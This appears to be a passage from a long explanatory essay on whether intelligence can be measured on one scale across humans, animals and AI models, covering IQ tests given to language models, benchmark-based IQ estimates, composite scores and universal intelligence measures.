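Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence in 2017 and found considerable support for a general factor within some species, especially mice and rats. A mouse that learns one maze quickly tends to do better on other learning tasks. The evidence within primate species was more mixed. A 2020 reanalysis of 44 animal datasets by Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues put the average correlation between tasks at about 0.2, well below the 0.5 common between human subtests.

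Cremieux lists donkeys, lemurs, cleaner fish and several birds among the species with signs of a general factor, but calls this only suggestive, since the cause may differ from the one in humans. Fear is an obvious possible cause. A mouse that freezes in unfamiliar places will do worse in every maze than one that explores, even if both learn equally fast. Researchers can try to allow for this by measuring boldness separately.

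A general factor among mice describes only how mice differ from one another, just as g describes only how humans differ, so it doesn't help us put a mouse and a human on the same scale.

### The chimpanzee who remembered numbers

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, outperformed university students on a memory task. Numerals appeared briefly at random places on a touch screen, white squares then covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When five numerals were visible for about a fifth of a second, Ayumu got about 80 percent of trials right and the students about 40 percent. Newspapers reported that chimpanzees had better memories than people.

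Ayumu had practised with numerals for years, unlike the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task, and both reached Ayumu's level. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students who did better than Ayumu. Two people are a very small sample, but enough to refute the claim that humans can't do it.

The original scores were correct, but they reflected both memory and practice, and the two species had practiced different amounts. The students who solved the oddity puzzles in the last section had the opposite unfair advantage, because the experimenters told them what to do. A chimpanzee can look better or worse than a human on a task depending on the practice and instructions each has had.

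IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a more extreme case, Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was watching for tiny movements people made when it reached the right number. The same answers that usually show a child can add therefore did not show that Hans could.

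### Wechsler tests given to AI models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can read a test's instructions. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, a psychologist gave an early version of ChatGPT the verbal part of a Wechsler test, but left out the subtest on repeating digits because the program had no human-like short-term memory. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave that subtest to six somewhat later models, and all six scored 19, the highest possible mark.

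A person must hold the digits in mind after the examiner has finished speaking, but a language model still has them in the text it is processing and can copy them out. The same question therefore measures memory in people but not in language models, so these models' results are not evidence of extraordinary memory.

The other results were very uneven. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 141 on verbal comprehension, 150 on working memory and 58 on perceptual reasoning, which involves pictures and patterns. The three scores average 116, like those of a bright student, but the verbal score is 83 points above the perceptual one. If verbal and perceptual scores correlate at 0.6, roughly the human figure, a lead that large would occur in about one person in three billion. Even within the verbal part, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got the top mark of 19 for general knowledge but a 6 for vocabulary, though people's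 scores on these two subtests are closely correlated.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues warn against assuming that abilities have the same structure in brains and in machine-learning models. They then wrote a harder test for models, with strings of up to 1,600 digits, whereas Wechsler's test stops at nine. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90 percent of the test's problems about balancing scales when they were presented in words but only 69 percent in pictures. The researchers suspected a basic limitation in how such models are built.

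Their later results make that less convincing. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97 percent of both versions. It scored 80 percent at finding what was missing from a picture, up from 53 percent for the oldest model. The earlier low perceptual scores were real failures, but they may have come more from difficulty reading images than from poor reasoning, much as the immigrants' low scores on the word problem came from difficulty with English.

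### Tracking AI's puzzle scores

The machine IQs that appear in the news mostly come from Tracking AI, a website that regularly gives models two sets of pattern puzzles. One is a public test by Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs, and the other is unpublished so that its answers can't get into the models' training data. Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) explains that the public test has 35 visual puzzles. Models that can process images get the pictures, and the others get written descriptions. If a model refuses to answer, Tracking AI may ask again up to ten times.

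An unpublished test is needed because public puzzles may appear in a model's training data. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public puzzles but only 116 on the unpublished ones, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. Training on the public puzzles may explain part of the 20-point gap, though the two tests could also differ in difficulty.

By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on the unpublished test and Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable was second with 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). Leaked answers are unlikely to explain these scores. The models can solve new puzzles of this type that most people can't.

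The April 2026 results on the public test are much odder. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* gives the full table, in which eight models have a score for each format:

| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles as images |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT 5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude-4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 |
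| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| Claude-4.6 Sonnet | 106 | 94 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

GPT 5.4 Pro ties for first place when the puzzles are images but comes last when they are text, with a score 72 IQ points lower. The median gap between formats is about 20 points, while a person who takes two IQ tests that correlate at 0.8 typically gets scores about 6 points apart.

Across these eight models, the correlation between scores from words and scores from images is almost zero. Without GPT 5.4 Pro it is 0.73, so one strange result accounts for most of the disagreement. That model's score of 73 probably doesn't reflect poor reasoning. Maxim Lott, who runs Tracking AI, once calculated that random guessing would earn about 64, so 73 is close to what a model would get if something had gone wrong with its answers. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* had reported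 a score of 150 for the same model earlier that month, possibly from images. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports that "GPT 5.5 Pro", which is probably the same model, scored 73 on the public test and 130 on the unpublished one.

Format doesn't always matter this much. According to ETtoday, GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the unpublished test whether the questions came as words or images. If later models are as consistent, the weakness in the April table will prove temporary. The table still shows that a particular model's IQ score can depend more on how the questions are presented than on anything we would call intelligence.

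### Checking invariance in a machine

Cremieux attempted a proper check of whether a test measures the same thing in people and in Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024. The test had 26 pattern puzzles, and a formula based on a single ability fitted the results of a human sample very well. Cremieux put the puzzles into words and had Claude take the test fifty times. The formula couldn't be fitted to Claude's results because the fifty attempts were nearly identical, leaving too little variation to estimate the loadings, which describe how scores vary with ability.

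Fifty runs of one model are more like one person taking the test fifty times than like fifty people taking it once. Testing many different models would give a better sample, but it would still not resemble a sample of unrelated people. Different models often learn from much the same text, and models from one company may be closely related.

Cremieux then made a simpler comparison of which puzzles each group found easy. Groups of people with different amounts of training largely agreed with one another, but Claude's pattern of successes was almost unrelated to theirs. To see whether presenting the puzzles in words explained the difference, Cremieux gave the verbal version to 36 people on an online forum. Their results also agreed with those of the other people, and had a correlation of −0.08 with Claude's.

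This is decent evidence that Claude 3 Opus was not solving the puzzles as people do, but it doesn't apply to current models. If a weak model guesses on most puzzles, which ones it gets right will be mostly random, however it solves the few it understands. A very strong model gets nearly everything right, so no puzzle is hard enough for a useful comparison with people.

Newer checks mostly concern personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes one in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, as if someone claimed to be both talkative and quiet. Their answers also didn't fall into the five groups that human answers do, although they scored well on a standard measure of reliability. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) concludes from several such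 studies that a questionnaire doesn't measure the same property in language models as it does in people.

Solving a puzzle is different from describing one's own character, so reasoning tests might keep their meaning when given to a model even if personality tests do not. But nobody has shown that reasoning tests do so for current models, and reading a model's score as a human IQ requires that evidence.

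### Benchmarks converted into IQs

In May 2026 Ryan Shea launched AI IQ, a website that places more than fifty AI models on the bell curve of human IQ. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* reports that some business users welcomed it as easier to follow than another table of results, while researchers called the framework misleading.

The site estimates these models' IQs from their results on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, rather than giving them an IQ test. According to Digital Today, it uses 12 public benchmarks in abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning, converts the results into estimated IQs and averages the four areas.

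Each conversion requires someone to decide which IQ corresponds to, say, 60 percent on a programming benchmark. For an IQ test, the scores of a norm sample determine this. Without a representative sample of people who have taken all 12 benchmarks, whoever draws the conversion curve has to estimate, and a steeper curve would spread the same models' IQ scores further apart.

Averaging the scores creates another problem. As on a Wechsler test, someone equally far above average on every part ranks even higher on the total. If the four areas correlated at 0.5 among people, a person who scored 130 in each would have an IQ of 138, but a plain average gives 130.

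The site can still be useful for following progress, since a model that does better on all 12 benchmarks will rank higher under any sensible conversion. But the bell curve is misleading because it suggests that the models can be ranked among people.

### What a machine's score supports

GPT-5.6's score of 136 means that it solved as many puzzles as a person who ranks above about 99 percent of people. This claim doesn't require measurement invariance, because it concerns only the number of right answers. We can also say that one model solves more puzzles than another if both get the same puzzles in the same format and the gap is larger than the variation between runs.

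"GPT-5.6 is more intelligent than 99 percent of people" is a different claim, because it requires the puzzles to measure the same thing in GPT-5.6 as in people. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, point out that a model can reach a right answer by sound reasoning, by completing a memorised pattern or by coincidence, and that a single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these. People take shortcuts too, but we have a century of data on what else a person with a given score can usually do.

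We also rely on those data to predict anything from a human IQ. The odds of better grades or job ratings in an earlier section came from following people, so we can't apply them to a machine. Cremieux gives an example in which the predictions failed even for humans. Students' scores the first time they took a medical school admission test correlated with intelligence and predicted their grades three years later, but when they retook it, their scores depended more on memory and no longer predicted their grades. If retaking a test can make it lose its predictive value for the same students, we shouldn't expect the predictions to hold for a program that has trained on thousands of puzzles.

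Low scores are no easier to interpret. In a person, a score of 73 would suggest a need for help with daily life, but GPT 5.4 Pro, which scored 73, could write working software. Testing a machine on a sample of the work is a better way to learn whether it can do a job. METR does this when it compares models with skilled people on the same tasks. The number of tasks completed means the same for both, but using it to predict how the machine will do at other work again assumes that its abilities are correlated as they are in people.

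## Whether all minds can be placed on one line

A single score ranks people fairly well because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Animals and AI models don't necessarily follow this pattern. A person and a machine may each be far better than the other at some tasks, in which case which one counts as more intelligent can depend on how we combine their scores.

### Dominance and composite scores

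Suppose we score three abilities from 0 to 10. A person gets 6 on all three, and a machine gets 10, 10 and 2. The winner depends on how we turn these into one number:

| Composite score | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6 | 7.3 |
| Average with 60% of the weight on the third ability | 6 | 5.2 |
| Geometric mean | 6 | 5.8 |

The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which penalises uneven results. With a weighted average, the machine wins if the third ability has less than half the weight.

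Another mind might score 2, 2 and 1. The person and the machine both dominate it, which means each is at least as good at everything we compared and better at something. It loses to both however we weight the abilities. When neither of two minds dominates the other, we can always reverse the result by putting enough weight on something the loser does better.

To establish dominance, we need to know only which mind ranks higher on each ability. A 10 is above a 6 however we stretch the scale. An average also assumes that a point of memory is worth a fixed number of points of reasoning, which is harder to justify.

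Ranking minds by who scores higher on more abilities doesn't always put them in order, because the results can be circular. If Ann scores 3, 2 and 1 on three abilities, Ben scores 1, 3 and 2, and Cat scores 2, 1 and 3, then Ben beats Ann on two of the three, Cat beats Ben on two, and Ann beats Cat on two.

Dominance, where one person is better than another at every ability measured, is much more common among people than it would be if abilities were unrelated. With ten unrelated abilities, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people was better at all ten would be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.2 percent. If the abilities are normally distributed and each pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, as Wechsler subtests roughly do, the chance is 2/11, or about 18 percent. These positive correlations, known as the positive manifold, therefore make people much easier to rank, though in about four out of five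 pairs of people, each person is still better at something.

Which composite to use depends on the work. Suppose the scores are chances of success, so the machine succeeds 100, 100 and 20 percent of the time on the three abilities and the person succeeds 60 percent of the time on each. An average suits work where each job needs only one ability and each ability is needed equally often. The machine then succeeds 73 percent of the time and the person 60 percent. A geometric mean suits jobs that need all three abilities, where the machine succeeds 20 percent of the time and the person 21.6 percent (0.6³).

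If the machine does the first two parts of a three-part job and the person does the third, they succeed 60 percent of the time, about three times as often as either would alone. The mind that scores 2, 2 and 1 could not improve on any part of either one's work.

### The case against a line

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea that minds can be placed on one line in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He compares it to the old ladder of evolution, which put fish on a low rung and humans at the top even though every living species has been evolving for equally long. He points out that nobody knows how to rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses, horses and gorillas by intelligence. He also says that a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns. This probably overstates squirrels' memory, but a single ability of this kind is enough to show that people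 don't match or exceed squirrels in every mental ability.

A machine that was better than every person at every intellectual task would be smarter than humans however the tasks were weighted, and we could say so without placing all minds on one line. Kelly therefore goes too far in concluding that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Bostrom defines superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, which comes close to this case.

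Kelly also predicts that no single machine will do everything better than we do, because engineers always face trade-offs. Machines as a group can outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. This is a better argument, but it is a prediction about what engineers will build, so it can turn out to be wrong. It also seems weaker for software than for machinery, because a language model can run a calculator or a chess program, while a crane can't turn into a sewing machine.

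Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish familiar intelligence, which resembles ours, from strange intelligence, which combines abilities and failures in ways we rarely see in people. They expect AI's intelligence to be strange. They argue that a single score for general intelligence would depend on how someone listed and weighted every type of task. One list and set of weights might give a system a score of 3.56, but another that is about as plausible could give a very different number.

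An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no person would make, but people fall for optical illusions that wouldn't fool a machine. Neither mistake alone is good evidence of low general ability.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think it is unfair to judge other minds only in surroundings that suit us. We achieve very little in the deep sea or the sky, and we would compare poorly with dolphins if judged by echolocation.

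They recognise that the strength of their objection depends on how closely abilities correlate. A single number loses a lot of information when the correlations are weak but little when they are strong. They also accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure. So some comparisons come out the same way under nearly every weighting, even if no weighting is uniquely correct.

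### The case that an imperfect line is still useful

Yudkowsky defends rough rankings in a 2025 short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, believes he has reached the top tier of chess, where he thinks players have different strengths and nobody is simply better than anyone else. An International Master visits the town and beats him easily while playing two other people and editing an essay. Humman still denies that the visitor is better, arguing that a single number can't capture a whole style of play.

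A young woman called Tessa replies that chess ratings require only that results are mostly transitive: if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, then the first will usually beat the third. The ratings don't require a single quantity inside a player's head. Chess results happen to follow this pattern, so we can predict games by treating the players as if they stood on a line.

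Tessa also explains why the results are transitive. We could compare the moves two players would make in every possible position, and each time draw an arrow toward the player with the better move. The arrows would not all point the same way, but if 90 percent of them point toward one player, that player will win most games. The line summarizes many small differences, most of which favor the same player.

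Humman's argument also rules out comparisons that he accepts. If minds can't be compared because intelligence has many parts, then Humman can't be called smarter than a squirrel. He rejects this conclusion and says that comparisons stop making sense only at his own level.

The story is convincing about chess and about people who reject only the comparisons they dislike. It is less convincing about minds in general because, as its International Master tells Humman, one player can be simply better than another in "the smaller universe of chess", but the world is wider. Chess players can be ranked because they all play the same game and a win counts the same for everyone, whereas a bat and an accountant have no common game.

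Humman then proposes that he and the master play as a team, so that each can cover the other's weaknesses. This would make sense for the person who scores 6, 6, 6 and the machine that scores 10, 10, 2, but it is a bad idea for Humman and the master. The master would choose better moves in nearly every position, and explaining a position to Humman would take longer than solving it.

On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" to the question *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* They accept that intelligence is complicated and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they argue that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans have still far surpassed chimpanzees. They think AI could surpass humans in the same way.

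So the two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Neither believes that a mind contains an amount of intelligence, and both accept that some minds are far more capable than others at a given range of tasks. For Chilson and Schwitzgebel, general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments that interest us. The word "intelligence" doesn't specify how much each ability counts, but a more specific question can. Yudkowsky and Soares ask who would end up in control of the world, and for that purpose a squirrel's memory for acorns counts for almost nothing.

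They disagree mainly about machines that don't exist yet. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI works differently from a brain. Even if they are right, this may not be much comfort, since humans came to control the forests where chimpanzees live even though chimpanzees climb better.

### Measures for every possible mind

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing the tasks by including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and turn this definition into a formula.

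An agent here is anything that chooses actions. It acts in an environment, which responds with observations and rewards. In a coin-guessing game, for example, the guesses are the actions and the winnings are the rewards. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. An agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(agent) = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K) × expected total reward

K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count the most.

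The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. An IQ test might ask what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. The test counts 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. An agent that expects simple patterns will also do well under Legg and Hutter's measure.

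Here is an invented example with only three environments:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple game | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Harder game | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner's total is 0.6/4 + 0.4/16 = 0.175, while the chess program's is about 0.001. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

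The complexity of an environment depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose we switch to a language in which chess is a built-in command that takes 1 bit, and the two games take 4 and 6 bits. The chess program's total rises to 0.5 and the learner's falls to 0.044, so the ranking reverses although neither agent has changed.

Changing the reference machine can add only a limited number of bits to any program, because a translator between the two machines' languages has a fixed length. Legg and Hutter take some reassurance from this, though they acknowledge that rankings can change. But each bit added to or removed from a program's length halves or doubles the weight of an environment, so a translator of only 20 bits could change that weight by a factor of about a million.

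Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of reference machine can bring any agent's score arbitrarily close to zero. Their proof uses an environment in which the first action determines all later reward. The action the agent would choose leads to zero reward forever, and any other action leads to full reward forever. On a suitable reference machine, this environment carries 99.9 percent of the weight, so the agent scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The proof applies even to AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the original machine. Leike and Hutter also proved that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, gets close to the highest score on some machine.

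They also show that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards the one and punishes the other from then on. Dominance therefore always depends on which tasks are compared. The other two minds dominate the one that scores 2, 2 and 1 only because we compared three particular abilities.

Mr. Humman uses a similar theorem to argue that nobody is better than anyone else at chess. Tessa answers that real life has regularities, so some ways of acting work better than others. For example, a bet that an electron will have the same charge tomorrow could lose only in a very odd world.

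This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the theorem as a description of everyday life. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural.

However, nobody has managed to define a natural machine. One mathematician looked for a neutral average over all machines and found that none exists. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine still leaves open which machine should be the standard.

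In practice, the measure may depend less on the choice of machine than the proofs suggest. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness approximated the measure by testing agents on randomly generated programs for one very simple machine. Minor changes to the machine made little difference to the results. However, they compared only a few simple agents, and their finding doesn't cover large changes to the machine or agents as different as a person and a language model.

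*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises another objection, that an agent's score depends almost entirely on fairly simple environments, although nearly all environments are more complex. This could matter a great deal for people, whose brains specialise in the complicated information from their senses. Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how a person would score, and suggest that some machine-learning programs might score almost as high.

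Yudkowsky proposed a different universal measure in his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. We rank all possible outcomes by how much an agent wants them, then find the share that rank at least as high as the one it achieved. Each halving of that share adds one bit of optimisation power, so an agent has exerted 10 bits if the share is 1 in 1,024, or 1 in 2¹⁰.

Ten books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 orders. Someone who wants them in alphabetical order and puts them that way has exerted log₂(3,628,800) = 21.8 bits of optimization power. Unlike an average of test scores, this measure requires only the order of the agent's preferences, and it applies equally to a person, a beaver or a computer.

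However, the result depends heavily on how many outcomes we count. The same person exerts 28.8 bits when sorting twelve books, although this takes no more intelligence. An ordinary program that sorts a million titles exerts over 18 million bits. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by treating intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, so an agent scores lower if it uses more resources. But then we have to choose weights again, because we must decide which domains to include and how to compare a watt of electricity with an hour of thought.

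### A general factor among AI models

If abilities were correlated closely enough in the minds we meet, the choice of weights would hardly matter. Krakauer looked for such correlations in published results for 39 AI models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single weighted sum of the scores, the first principal component, accounted for 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with the usual 40 to 60 percent for people.

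Most of that 90 percent could come from newer models being better at everything. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. In an invented example, three generations of models average 20, 50 and 80 on each of five benchmarks. Within each generation, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 and are unrelated to scores on the others. Across all three generations, the benchmarks still correlate at 600/700 = 0.86, and the first component accounts for 89 percent of the variation.

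Krakauer dealt with this by subtracting the score that each model's release date would predict. The first component then accounted for 77 percent, lower than before but still higher than among people. Some of that 77 percent may reflect size and spending, since a company's flagship model usually does better at nearly everything than the cheaper model it releases the same day. Krakauer also cites an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac, which covered 591 models and found about 66 percent.

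He also argues that the general factor is weakening as companies build more specialised models. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent over the next six months and 64 percent after that. A weakening general factor would support the idea of strange intelligence, but the last figure comes from only four models. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, which destroys any real relationship, the first component still exceeded 64 percent about one time in twenty. With four models, this would happen by chance more often, so we can't tell from the 64 percent figure whether the general factor had weakened, vanished or stayed much the same.

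Between the first two of these periods, there was a smaller fall on five benchmarks, from 92 to 77 percent. It has slightly better support, with seven models in each period, and Krakauer considers it real. Scores near the maximum can also weaken correlations, because when every model gets over 90 percent on a benchmark, the differences between their scores are mostly noise.

His evidence for trade-offs is weaker than it looks. After he removed the first component, the 10 correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, and 7 of them were negative. He interprets this as models getting better at one ability by getting worse at another. But the five benchmarks contributed almost equally to that component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score from its five scores. The five remainders for each model must then add up to about zero, which makes them correlate at about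 −0.25 on average even if improving one ability never weakens another. The method alone therefore explains the average, which doesn't support Kelly's claim that every mind must be weaker in some abilities to be stronger in others.

Among the remainders, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science, and arithmetic with programming. So a single line ranks these models well on these tasks, though the models also specialise somewhat.

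That line runs through AI models only. Like the general factor among mice, it doesn't give us a scale that includes people.

### Averaging an uneven profile

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) compared AI with people more directly. They scored models on ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, with 100 percent representing a well-educated adult, and averaged the results. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 58 percent.

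These averages combine very uneven scores. GPT-5 scored 0 on storing long-term memories, so it kept nothing from one conversation for later use, but it matched the standard in mathematics. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects that an average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Using a geometric mean lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 0 percent and GPT-5's from 58 to 16 percent.

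The 16 percent figure depends on how the calculation handles zeros. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Replacing them with 1 percent instead would give GPT-5 a score of about 39 percent. The same profile can score 0, 16, 39 or 58 percent, depending on how we treat one missing ability.

The paper's preferred score averages over a range of formulas, from the plain average to one stricter than the geometric mean. It is 7 percent for GPT-4 and 24 percent for GPT-5. One argument for this score is that two versions of GPT-5 got about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, both closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of an educated adult's abilities are different units, and a puzzle test doesn't measure whether a model remembers last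 week's conversation.

The objection to the plain average is still reasonable for work that needs every ability. An assistant that forgets each day's instructions overnight would manage a six-month project badly, however good its mathematics. The same assistant might be excellent at answering separate questions, and for that purpose the average is a more accurate guide. An employer can make either judgement from the profile.

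### Scales anchored to the world's population

A profile is easier to read if a point means something similar on each ability. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to achieve this by defining each level by how many of the world's people could succeed at it:

level = −log_B(share of the world's population that would succeed)

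B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, one person in 10 succeeds at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3. A machine at level 3 in both reasoning and knowledge would be equally exceptional in each by human standards.

They began with 18 existing scales whose levels people had defined by describing the tasks, on the assumption that each level was about ten times as rare as the last. A language model rated how much of each ability every question in five public collections demanded. The researchers then compared these ratings with estimates of how many people would answer correctly, and found that the levels meant very different things:

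| Scale | Fitted base | People who would succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (the length of the task) | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 |

The last column applies the formula to their fitted bases. A machine at level 3 on every scale would look balanced before this correction, but it would be far more exceptional at long tasks than at knowledge. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was close to 1, so questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people. For social understanding, these questions even came out slightly easier, probably because there were too few of them. After the correction, current AI stood higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

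The weakest part is the estimate of what share of the world's population would succeed, because nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate this share from the results of people who took each test, accounting for age, schooling, language and health.

They checked the method by giving language models the results of a subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asking them to estimate the results of the whole sample. On one set of reasoning questions, the estimates were off by only 3 or 4 percentage points and correlated with the true results at 0.92 or more. On an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points and the correlations were only about 0.5 to 0.7. Using the subgroup's own results unadjusted gave a correlation of about 0.83, so the language models had made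 the estimates worse.

Extrapolating from a few thousand test-takers to all of humanity is a much larger step than extrapolating from the women in a sample to the whole sample, so the particular bases are provisional. The basic finding, that equal levels on different scales were not equally rare, is still easy to believe.

These scales also have a ceiling, as IQ does. If nobody can do a task, its level is infinite, so a task just beyond the best person's ability gets the same level as one far beyond it.

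### Success on one try and success every time

Even within one ability, an average can hide differences. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two systems can have the same average score even though one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some very easy ones. The first is easier to work with, because we know when to check its answers.

Dhar and colleagues suggest measuring generality instead of intelligence, meaning how well and how reliably a system performs across a range of tasks. This avoids arguing over what intelligence is, but someone still has to choose weights by deciding which tasks to include and how often each should appear.

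An average also doesn't show how consistent a system is. Suppose one model has a 97 percent chance of getting any question right, and each try is independent. It would get the same question right five times in a row 86 percent of the time, and twenty times in a row only 54 percent. Another model might always solve the same 97 percent of questions and always fail the rest. It would have the same average, but it would get 97 percent of the questions right twenty times in a row.

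People also make careless mistakes, so a fair comparison has to hold people and models to the same standard of consistency. Which of the two models is better depends on the job. The second suits work that repeats a few tasks we have already seen it do. The first is more useful when a wrong answer is easy to spot and does little harm, because it will get nearly every question right within two or three tries.

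## Whether a much higher intelligence would differ in kind

A machine that beat every person at every intellectual task might still think much as we do, only better. People who say that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to chimpanzees usually claim more than that, though they don't all claim the same thing.

### What "a different kind of mind" can mean

To "differ in kind" could mean that some of the stronger mind's solutions are unreachable, meaning the weaker mind could never find them with any amount of time and any tools. It could also mean that some solutions are unteachable, so that the weaker mind couldn't follow them even if a patient teacher explained them. Or the weaker mind might be able to do everything the stronger one does, but so slowly or unreliably that it loses every contest between them. This one-sided difference would strictly be a difference of degree.

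People can learn solutions they couldn't have found themselves, and they can understand the moves of opponents they can't beat. Hardly anyone could have invented calculus, but millions of teenagers learn it. A club chess player can understand a grandmaster's explanation of a move and still lose every game to the grandmaster. A mind presumably can't find a solution it can't be taught, since finding it would require grasping it. It is easy to prove that a contest is one-sided, but that doesn't show that any solution is beyond the loser's ability to find or learn.

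### The argument that nothing lies above us

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that humans may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory. The physicist David Deutsch replies to Rees in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes.

Deutsch gives Rees two options. The other mind may only have more speed and memory, in which case we can make up the difference with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. Or it may understand things in a way that no equipment would let us share. Deutsch thinks the second option amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, and he puts it on a level with belief in the Greek gods.

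The first half of the argument relies on a 1936 result by Alan Turing. He described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules, and showed that one such machine, the universal one, can imitate all the others given the right instructions. Nobody has found a step-by-step procedure it couldn't carry out with enough tape and time. A person with pen and paper can follow the same rules, so a patient enough person can compute whatever any computer can.

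In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch considers an alien brain with a special part for mathematical insight that human brains lack. He argues that this part could only work by sending signals to the rest of the brain, so a device that computed the same signals could do the same job for us.

One participant in an online discussion went further, arguing that the typical human is closer in kind to the best possible mind than to a honeybee, because somewhere between bees and humans, brains became able to learn anything that can be learned. People invented universal programs, but nobody can teach an ant to run one, even though its nervous system may also be a universal computer. On this view, minds above ours would be faster and have larger memories, but they would not differ from ours in kind.

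If this is right, no solution is unreachable or unteachable for us, and a superintelligence could differ from us only by winning every contest.

### At what IQ universality begins

A commenter in the same discussion asked whether the claim was true of a person with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90. The commenter also asked why, if it becomes true at some score, ten points fewer are not enough and ten points more only save time.

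If universality is all-or-nothing, it is hard to say which people have it, because test scores and performance at work vary smoothly, with no obvious gap where a boundary could go. One answer is that everyone without serious brain damage has it. The only other answer is that universality comes in degrees, in which case we have no reason to assume that the most able humans have the highest degree.

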